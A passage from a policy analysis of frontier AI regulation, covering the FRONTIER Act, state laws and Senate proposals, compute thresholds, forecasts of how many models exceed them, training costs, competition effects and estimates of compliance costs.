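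Pritzker presented the law as a substitute for federal action, saying that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

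The bill covers any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications by the developer. Two higher tiers depend on money, measured over the previous 36 months and counting affiliates:

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending.
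- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

A developer has to meet both tests to enter a tier. A research company that spent $20 billion but sold almost nothing would stay at the lowest level, as would a retailer with huge sales that spent $500 million on AI. Spending on security and evaluation counts toward the total, so a developer's safety work could help move it into a higher tier. The Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the system could raise these figures but not lower them.

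All frontier developers would publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. They would report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer would also publish and follow a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements, hire an independent auditor every year, and normally report every three months on the risks of using its models internally.

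In the terms used earlier, the bill would require large developers to register, though one clause is worded like a licensing requirement. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for rejecting a complete one. Operating without a statement would cost $10,000 a day.

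The licenses would go to "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). A very large developer would have to retain an IVO to judge whether its safeguards were good enough, by the standard that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. The Under Secretary could revoke the license, for instance if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

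Once hired, the IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would not have to wait for a favorable opinion before releasing a model. However, the bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and strict rules could give an IVO's judgment somewhat more force in practice.

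The assessments would start a year after the first IVO with room for clients received its license, so a shortage of licensed assessors would delay the requirement. But the yearly audit of large developers would first be due one year after enactment, even if few competent auditors existed. The bill orders an annual study of barriers to entry in the market for IVOs, but not of barriers to entry among AI developers.

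The strongest power in the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in the state laws and requires the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days with renewals. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, but courts could hear only constitutional objections until there was a final order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

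Under the bill, emergency orders could apply to any developer above 10^26 FLOP, regardless of size. Federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through such an order. If the bill had been law in the summer of 2026, the government would have had to give written reasons and set a time limit to restrict Fable or GPT-5.6 on those grounds. The bill would not prevent restrictions on other grounds.

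The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause is aimed at.

In late August, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee session on the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By September 17, the full House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the chamber would not act on AI before a recess lasting past Election Day, and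 President Trump dismissed the need for urgent federal rules (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In December the FRONTIER Act remains a bill and, like every other bill of the 119th Congress, will expire in early January 2027 if the two chambers have not passed it by then.

### Proposals for advance permission

The 2023 framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley would have required licenses from an independent oversight body for "sophisticated" general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and for models used in risky settings, such as facial recognition. It set no compute threshold, so a small company selling facial recognition could have needed a license even if its model took little compute to train. The licensing plan did not become law.

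The proposal that best fits the term "compute-threshold licensing" came from Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King in April 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP that were either broadly capable or meant for use in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or nuclear work. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before training, and pass an evaluation and get a license before release. That body might have allowed open release of low-risk models and limited riskier ones to vetted customers. Several of the senators introduced a related bill in December 2024, which expired with that Congress a few weeks later.

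Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over material such as code, training data or model weights on request. Releasing a model without complying would be illegal and carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would not formally approve each model, so this is not quite a license, but an open-ended demand for material could delay a developer much as a license requirement would.

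In September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about their companies' products, the two senators urged Senate leaders to hold a vote on the bill, which has not become law. In their letter, as quoted by Solender, they wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

Another group of senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, was meanwhile negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports these terms, drawing on a Reuters account whose sources were two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks.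 Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions.

The negotiators had published no text when those reports appeared, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election.

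Opponents blocked a separate bill that would have required developers to give the government access to models 45 days before release. A fixed wait would delay every covered developer equally, but it could hurt a company whose only product is awaiting release more than one with several already on sale, because the first has less income in the meantime.

The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A pause could protect incumbents more than a license would if they could keep selling existing models while challengers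 could not build competing ones. If the ban also covered existing models, as Reason's title suggests, incumbents would lose the most. Congress has not passed the bill. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
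| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission can exempt or add models | Test the model, reduce risks, secure it, report incidents | 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million yearly revenue | Model and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | $1 million per violation, for large developers | In force |
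| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus an ownership filing | $1 million, then $3 million | Effective January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus yearly outside audits | $1 million, then $3 million | Effective January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 FLOP, with two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Reports; then framework and yearly audit; then licensed assessors | $1 million a day per violation; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Bill |
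| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological models | Report training plans, security and test results | Under the Defense Production Act | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, reasonable care, audits | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal framework (2023) | Advanced general-purpose models and risky uses | License | Not fixed | Not enacted |
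| Romney framework (2024) | Above 10^26 FLOP, plus broad ability or a dangerous field | License before release | Not fixed | Related bill expired |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Take part in federal testing before release | At least $1 million a day | Bill |
| Senate talks | Most advanced capabilities | Duty of care; government can block releases | No text | Stalled in September |
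| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and "precursor" traits | Prohibition and pause | Criminal, by Reason's account | Bill |

### What developers A, B and C would owe

All three invented developers would fall under the EU Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but their obligations would differ. The table assumes that each developer offers its models in Europe and that C has a legal entity that can act as the developer.

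| Duty | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish information about each new model | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Report serious incidents | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Notify or register with the authority | A, B, C | None | A, B |
| Assess and reduce catastrophic or systemic risks | A, B, C | A, under its own framework | A, B, under a framework that meets federal standards |
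| Report regularly on internal use | None | A | A, B |
| Undergo a yearly outside audit | None | None | A, B |
| Retain a licensed assessor | None | None | A |
| Obey an order to restrict a model | A, B, C | None | A, B, C |

In Europe the three developers have the same duties because revenue does not determine who is covered, but it does affect the maximum fine. If each developer's revenue is spread evenly over the 36 months, A earns about $13.3 billion a year and its maximum fine is 3 percent of that, or about $400 million. For B and C the maximum is €15 million, because that is more than 3 percent of their revenue. It is roughly a quarter of B's yearly revenue and ten times C's. The Act requires fines to be proportionate, but small developers still face far larger maximum fines relative to their revenue.

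SB 53 requires much less of the challengers. B earns about $67 million a year, well under the $500 million threshold, so it owes the same short reports as C, and only A has to publish a framework. The New York and Illinois laws will divide the developers similarly, and only A will have to pay for Illinois's audits.

The FRONTIER Act would move B into the heavier group, as a large developer, because B has four times the required revenue and twice the required AI spending. The revenue test is $50 million over 36 months, which averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the state figure. A developer that qualified after the law's first year would have only 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. If the bill also displaced the state laws, B would go from having few more duties than C to having many of A's duties.

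A would still have the heaviest duties, since only A would have to retain a licensed assessor. C would stay in the lowest tier because it has a tenth of the required revenue and less than a third of the required spending, but its exposure to penalties would be greater than in California. The FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $1 million a day applies to every frontier developer, so a model report published ten days late could cost C as much as $10 million, or twice its revenue over three years. The same fine would equal 5 percent of B's revenue and about 0.03 percent of A's.

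## How many developers train above the thresholds

All three invented developers train above 10^26 FLOP, but few real companies have publicly crossed that line. Supporters of licensing cite this to argue that a threshold would exempt almost all developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that by 2030 a frontier run could take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, tens of millions of chips and hundreds of billions of dollars, which no university, startup or open-source group could afford. A government could therefore concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies, whose compliance costs would be a small fraction of their development spending.

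This argument is about the frontier, but the laws use a fixed number. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 2,000 times the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The paper assumes that governments will raise the threshold as the frontier moves. If they don't, the number of companies above it will depend on the cost of 10^26 FLOP, not the cost of training at the frontier.

### Counts of models and developers

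The most complete public list comes from Epoch AI, which searched recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular open models. By mid-2025 it had found 33 models from 12 organizations trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

| Developer | Country | Models at or above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 |
| Google | United States | 6 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 |
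| Meta | United States | 2 |
| xAI | United States | 2 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 |
| Mistral | France | 2 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 2 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 |
| Huawei | China | 1 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 |
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33, but the other developers include three Chinese companies, a French startup and an oil company. At least three of the models are open-weight: Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2. Another 22 models were probably below the line, but the researchers could not rule out that they were above it. In a later table, Epoch AI puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make Alibaba at least the thirteenth developer and the fourth from China. More than "a handful of firms" were already above the EU's threshold when its duties took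 effect in August 2025.

The description fits the American threshold better. Only two models on the mid-2025 list, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the researchers thought anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 was plausible for Claude Opus 4. The later table has no figure for Claude Opus 4 but lists xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls Grok 4 the largest known training run. In May 2026, Sexton (2026) still wrote in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that only a handful of models were believed to have passed 10^26.

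These counts are low partly because the leading companies have stopped publishing the details outsiders need to estimate training compute. The later table lists GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026, without compute figures. The existing figures are rough. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident" if they should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of 30. Grok 4's figure is speculative, so its true training compute could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

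Spending and hardware are better evidence for 2026. Epoch AI (2026) believes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have the most computing capacity of any AI developers. The largest AI data center it knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If training ran at 40 percent of the chips' top speed, that site could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in just over four days. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. All five companies have very probably crossed 10^26, most of them more than once. It is harder to tell whether Alibaba, ByteDance or other Chinese companies have. A fair guess for late 2026 is that five to ten developers have crossed it, but nobody outside the companies can check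 that number.

### The price of reaching a threshold

The price of a training run's computation is the number of operations, divided by the operations a chip performs in an hour, times the hourly price of the chip:

cost = T / (3600 × s × u) × p

Here T is the threshold in FLOP, s is the chip's top speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed that training achieves, and p is the price of one chip for one hour.

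A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent utilization, performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $139 million, and reaching 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million. These figures are twice Heim and Koessler's for 2024, because the result depends heavily on the hourly price and the utilization. Epoch AI assumes that utilization lies between 20 and 60 percent, and over that range the cost of 10^26 FLOP falls from $278 million to $93 million.

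Hardware prices give a second estimate. An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. It costs $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of the servers and networking. If a $36,000 chip loses 36 percent of its value in a year, the rate that Epoch AI uses, it costs its owner about $1.48 an hour. A 10^26 FLOP run then costs $104 million, before electricity and buildings.

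The H100 came out in 2022, and newer chips do more work per dollar. If the computation that a dollar of hardware buys has grown 1.3-fold a year since mid-2023, as Epoch AI projected, the same run costs about $43 million in late 2026, and a 10^25 run costs about $4 million. A company that rents chips may pay much more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and a shortage can keep rental prices high even as chips improve. A reasonable estimate for the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run today is $40 million to $140 million.

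One such run would cost at most a quarter of a percent of developer A's three-year AI spending, 2 to 7 percent of B's, and 14 to 46 percent of C's.

### Why so few developers cross 10^26

Thousands of companies could pay $140 million for something they thought worthwhile, so the cost of a single run can't explain why so few have crossed the American threshold. Before the final run, developers also pay for a long series of experiments, some of which fail. Epoch AI used documents from the January 2026 Hong Kong stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to compare their spending on final training runs with their total spending on research computing. The share spent on final runs differed between the two, and Epoch AI had data on only three developers, too few to explain why. An entrant therefore can't calculate its research budget from the threshold.

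An entrant also needs all the chips at once. Completing a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days at 40 percent utilization takes about 29,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $1 billion to buy. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Owning chips matters less than one might conclude from these figures, because companies can rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI calculates that the five developers with the most resources probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped AI chips equal to about 2 million H100s, nearly 70 times what a 100-day run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold requires. The difficulty for a challenger is paying to rent a large block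 of chips for months, often from a cloud company that sells its own models or has invested in a rival.

Skilled staff are also scarce. Few people have managed a training run on tens of thousands of chips, and the incumbents can outbid a startup for these people. Inflection, which had two models on the mid-2025 list, lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, though no AI law based on compute had restricted it.

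Economies of scale strengthen all of these barriers. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, so the average cost of a query is

average cost = F / q + c

where F is the cost of training, q is the number of queries and c is the cost of answering one. If F is $139 million, training adds 1.4 cents to each query for a company that answers 10 billion of them, and $1.39 for a company that answers 100 million. The larger company can set a price that its smaller rival could not survive on, and spend the profit on the next model.

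Developers also have little time to earn the money back. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead lasted a little over three months. Developers therefore pay F repeatedly, and a company that falls behind on revenue will soon struggle to pay for its next training run.

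A financial crash could further reduce the number of developers training above the thresholds. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, compares AI with the railroads and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust unless regulators act first.

No Western government has required a training license, so licensing cannot have caused the present concentration. Strong forces already push small developers out, so most of the concentration would probably happen with or without a license. Licensing could still add to it, because a developer that has barely raised the money to train is the one most likely to give up when a law adds another cost or a delay.

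### How a fixed line moves down the market

The cost of computation falls over time, and a fixed threshold becomes cheaper to reach. If the cost of an operation halves every h years, a run that costs C today will cost

C × 2^(−t/h)

after t years. With a two-year halving time, 10^26 FLOP goes from $139 million to about $35 million in four years and to under $9 million in eight. A 1.3-fold yearly gain implies a halving time of about 2.6 years. Starting from $139 million, that slower trend gives about $49 million after four years, and starting from the late-2026 hardware estimate of $43 million, it gives $15 million by the end of 2030. On the same trend, a company with $10 million for a single run could cross the line in the summer of 2032.

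Compliance also becomes more burdensome each year for the smallest developer covered, even if the threshold and paperwork stay the same. If a license cost $3 million in fees and staff time, it would add 2 percent to the cost of a $139 million training run and almost 9 percent to the cost of a $35 million run.

Training runs that were at the frontier of the field about five years ago are now within a small company's budget. Epoch AI found only two models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Developers released more than 40 at that scale in 2023, and by May 2025 the total was at least 324. A run of that size now costs about $140,000 at $2 a chip-hour. Fewer developers have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the number is growing. GPT-4 is the earliest model above that threshold on the mid-2025 list, and 12 organizations had reached it a little over two years after GPT-4's release.

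Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the Biden administration chose that figure in 2023. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the figure, which was set just above the largest models of the day. Three states have since copied it.

### Forecasts of the number of models

Maldonado and Sexton both cite Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast. The researchers first projected the largest training run in each future year from the money invested in its hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. They then assumed that the year's other models would be distributed below the largest one as models had been since 2010, and drew random samples to count how many exceeded each threshold. The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that set records or have many users, and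 does not count fine-tuned versions of existing models separately.

The researchers ran three scenarios. In the median scenario, past trends continue. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off after companies finish the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
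| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Both sides of the debate can find support in this table. In the median scenario, only 11 models released in 2030 come within a tenth of the largest run, so the frontier remains small. But 235 models have crossed 10^26 FLOP by then, and that threshold, which once marked the frontier, is an average amount of compute for a notable model.

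A second set of projections from 2025, which also extrapolates current trends, gives a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval 45 to 148) and 165 above 10^25 FLOP (103 to 306). The Epoch AI median reaches 80 models above 10^26 FLOP about a year earlier, which hardly matters for a law meant to last a decade.

Parts of the forecast can be tested by December 2026. The number of notable models is close to the trend. Epoch AI extrapolated to 88 for 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 from the United States and 30 from China, excluding other countries.

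The size of the largest run is harder to check. In the median scenario, it grows 4.6-fold a year, from Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 to about 7 × 10^27 by now. The largest known run is still less than a tenth of that. Secrecy explains some of the difference, but even a 100-day run at the New Carlisle data center, at 40 percent utilization, would use only about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Unless developers have joined several sites together or trained for much longer, the largest runs have probably fallen behind the trend.

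The number of models above 10^26, which matters most for a licensing law, can't be confirmed. Two or three are visible, against a median projection of 10 by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. But the forecast assumes that outsiders can estimate a model's compute, and they no longer can for most leading models. The five developers with the most compute would reach 30 if each had completed six separate training runs since early 2025, not counting updates built on an existing model, which would be a fast pace. The true figure probably lies between the conservative scenario's 10 and the median's 30.

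These forecasts are for models, but developers would apply for the licenses. The mid-2025 list has 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, the median forecast of 235 models above 10^26 FLOP would mean about 85 developers, and the conservative scenario's 61 models would mean about 22. These are better read as upper estimates, because the ratio will probably rise as established companies add models and some developers drop out. If the numbers were half as large, the median forecast would still mean more than 40 companies, several times the 5 to 10 that supporters have in mind, but the conservative scenario would mean only about 11. The revenue tests in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would exempt most of these newcomers from the heavier duties, but a license triggered by compute alone would cover them all.

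### What one more competitor is worth

Even if the number of developers training above the thresholds stays at five or ten, critics of licensing can reply that each competitor matters more in such a small field.

Among firms of equal size, each new entrant reduces market concentration by less than the one before. US antitrust agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percent, which equals 10,000 / n for n equal firms. A sixth equal firm lowers the index by 333 points, from 2,000 to 1,667. A thirteenth lowers it by 64 points, and a hundred-and-first by one. Profit margins follow the same pattern in a standard model of competition among a few firms, in which each firm chooses how much to sell. The margin as a share of price is 1 / (n × ε), where ε measures how strongly customers respond to price. With ε equal to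 1, the margin falls from 20 percent with five firms to under 17 percent with six.

Real entrants start with less than an equal share, so a developer like B would barely move the index in its first years. It matters because it might grow into a leading developer. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, and by late 2026 it was spending at a rate close to $40 billion a year. A licensing requirement that stopped a company of Anthropic's 2023 size would have kept one of today's leaders out of the market, and no concentration statistic from 2023 would have shown the loss.

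xAI is the other telling case. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Had a license been required at that level, an entrant less than two years old would have been among the first applicants.

But xAI's case also weakens the critics' reply. It had one of the world's richest people behind it and a cluster worth billions of dollars, and a few million dollars in compliance costs would not have stopped it. The entrants who matter most to competition at the frontier usually have the most money, so compliance costs are least likely to deter them. A small company that crosses 10^26 FLOP in 2032 with a $10 million run is far easier to discourage, but it will be one of many and a long way from the frontier.

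A delay differs from a cost because spending more money does not shorten the wait. If most leaders hold first place for three months or less, an entrant that waits three months for approval may find that its best model has been surpassed by the time it comes out. This would hurt xAI as much as a poorer company. Incumbents would also have to wait, but they would already have products on sale.

### Strong models that stay below the line

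Some challengers may never reach the threshold. Epoch AI's table of models released up to mid-2026 lists estimated training compute alongside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is defined so that GPT-5 scores 150. The confidence labels matter because several of the compute estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Score | Weights |
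|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.1 | Closed |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 | Closed |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 144.2 | Closed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.6 | Open |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.4 | Open |
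| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 149.7 | Open |

Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with about one eighty-sixth of the estimated compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out less than nine months after GPT-5 and matched it with about a seventh of the estimated compute. If the estimates are right, all three open models are below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American threshold of 10^26. Sexton, a policy analyst, lists DeepSeek V4 among the seven frontier models of May 2026, but the duties that begin at those thresholds probably wouldn't apply to it. In the EU, its developer would still owe the lighter duties that apply to general-purpose models.

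Better algorithms account for some of this. According to Epoch AI, they cut the compute needed for a given capability by an estimated 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At the slower rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP after almost four years, and at the faster rate after 17 months.

A developer can also build on a stronger model. In distillation, the developer trains a smaller model on the larger one's outputs, so the smaller model learns much of what the larger one does without the developer having to repeat the large training run. Maldonado lists three other shortcuts. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, pruning removes parameters that contribute little, and sparse upcycling turns a finished model into a set of specialized parts, only a few of which run at a time. Each can produce a capable model for a fraction of the original cost. New York's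 RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the legislature dropped that provision in the March 2026 amendments.

Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that compute triggers depend on larger pre-training runs remaining the main source of progress. If companies found other routes, such as models that reason at length before answering, more of them would reach the frontier, and regulators could no longer rely on watching a few known firms. The essay appeared when some large runs had reportedly disappointed their developers, and it took seriously the possibility that gains from pre-training had stalled. They have not stalled, but companies found cheaper routes anyway.

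Developers training below the threshold are not far behind those above it, which is mostly good for competition. Epoch AI estimated in a June 2026 brief that open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. A license requirement at 10^26 FLOP would have done little to stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from competing.

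Every model that led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to late 2025 came from an American company, and the American leaders are the developers with the most compute. A developer can follow closely with less than 10^26 FLOP, but taking the lead may require more. A licensing threshold at that level could therefore leave close followers alone while holding back those that try to overtake the leaders. If so, the leading companies would be more secure than before, even with many competitors close behind.

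Researchers might look for this effect by checking whether models cluster just below a threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute is estimated at 97 percent of the EU's threshold, but the estimate could be off by a factor of 10, which puts the true figure anywhere from about 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Its closeness to the threshold is therefore not evidence of the effect on its own. A proper test would need the developers' own compute figures.

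If strong models can stay under the threshold, the safety case for licensing suffers more than competition does, because licensing would cover the companies that use the most training compute but miss others whose models are nearly as capable and, once released as open weights, impossible to recall. To be reasonably sure of covering the three open models in the table by compute alone, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP or less. A run of that size costs between $2 million and $6 million at the prices used above, which a modest startup could afford. The lower threshold would therefore also cover many of the small developers it was supposed to leave alone.

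## What compliance costs

A developer that crosses a compute threshold gives up only if complying takes more money than it can raise or more time than it can spare. No developer appears to have published what it spends on complying with a frontier AI law, so the debate relies on forecasts. Most of the forecasters were arguing for or against a rule, and two widely repeated figures are for a different kind of product.

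### What a developer pays for

Some costs are much the same for every developer. A safety framework, which explains how a developer will assess and limit catastrophic risk, takes about as long to write for a company with one model as for a company with ten. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains in its July 2026 summary of the rules that state laws make the framework's promises binding, so lawyers have to check it closely. Legal work also grows with the number of governments involved. From January 2027, a large developer selling in Europe and the United States will answer to the EU, California, New York and Illinois, and Illinois will charge it part of the cost of administering its law.

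Developers repeat evaluations for each new model. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act, expects them to bring in outside evaluators for most new frontier models, and at least every six months for their most capable ones. Incident reporting costs little until something goes wrong, when the Code gives a developer 2 to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

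| Cost | What makes it larger | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Number of different rulebooks | Fixed |
| Legal staff | Number of governments involved | Mostly fixed |
| Evaluations | Number of new models | Fixed per model, rising slowly with compute |
| Outside audits | Depth of the audit, number of systems | Mostly fixed per year |
| Security for model weights | Staff, data centers, skill of the likely thieves | Grows with the developer, above a minimum |
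| Incident reporting | Number of users and incidents | Grows with the developer |
| Waiting to release | Length of the wait, monthly spending | Grows with spending; worse without other income |

The argument that licensing would entrench incumbents rests mainly on fixed compliance costs, which weigh more heavily on smaller developers. Security costs grow with the size of the developer, so they fall less unevenly, but they can be far higher. Waiting for a license is also costly, but developers aren't billed for it, and most published estimates leave it out.

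### The Future Society's percentages

The figures that supporters of regulation can cite most easily are in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, which The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, published in December 2023 as EU negotiators were settling the final text of the AI Act. The nonprofit wanted binding rules to start at 10^24 FLOP and to be stricter than those under discussion. To get an upper bound, it estimated the cost of complying with the most demanding version then being considered, a European Parliament draft called Article 28b.

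| Training compute (FLOP) | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

For internal evaluation, the analysis assumes five extra employees for three months, at San Francisco salaries of up to €425,000 a year. Their work takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in compute. For external evaluation, it assumes that experts charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month, over one to three months, plus a flat €30,000. It also accounts for the chance of having to repeat the external evaluation after a failure, which it sets at 10 percent for a 10^24 model and 90 percent for a 10^26 model.

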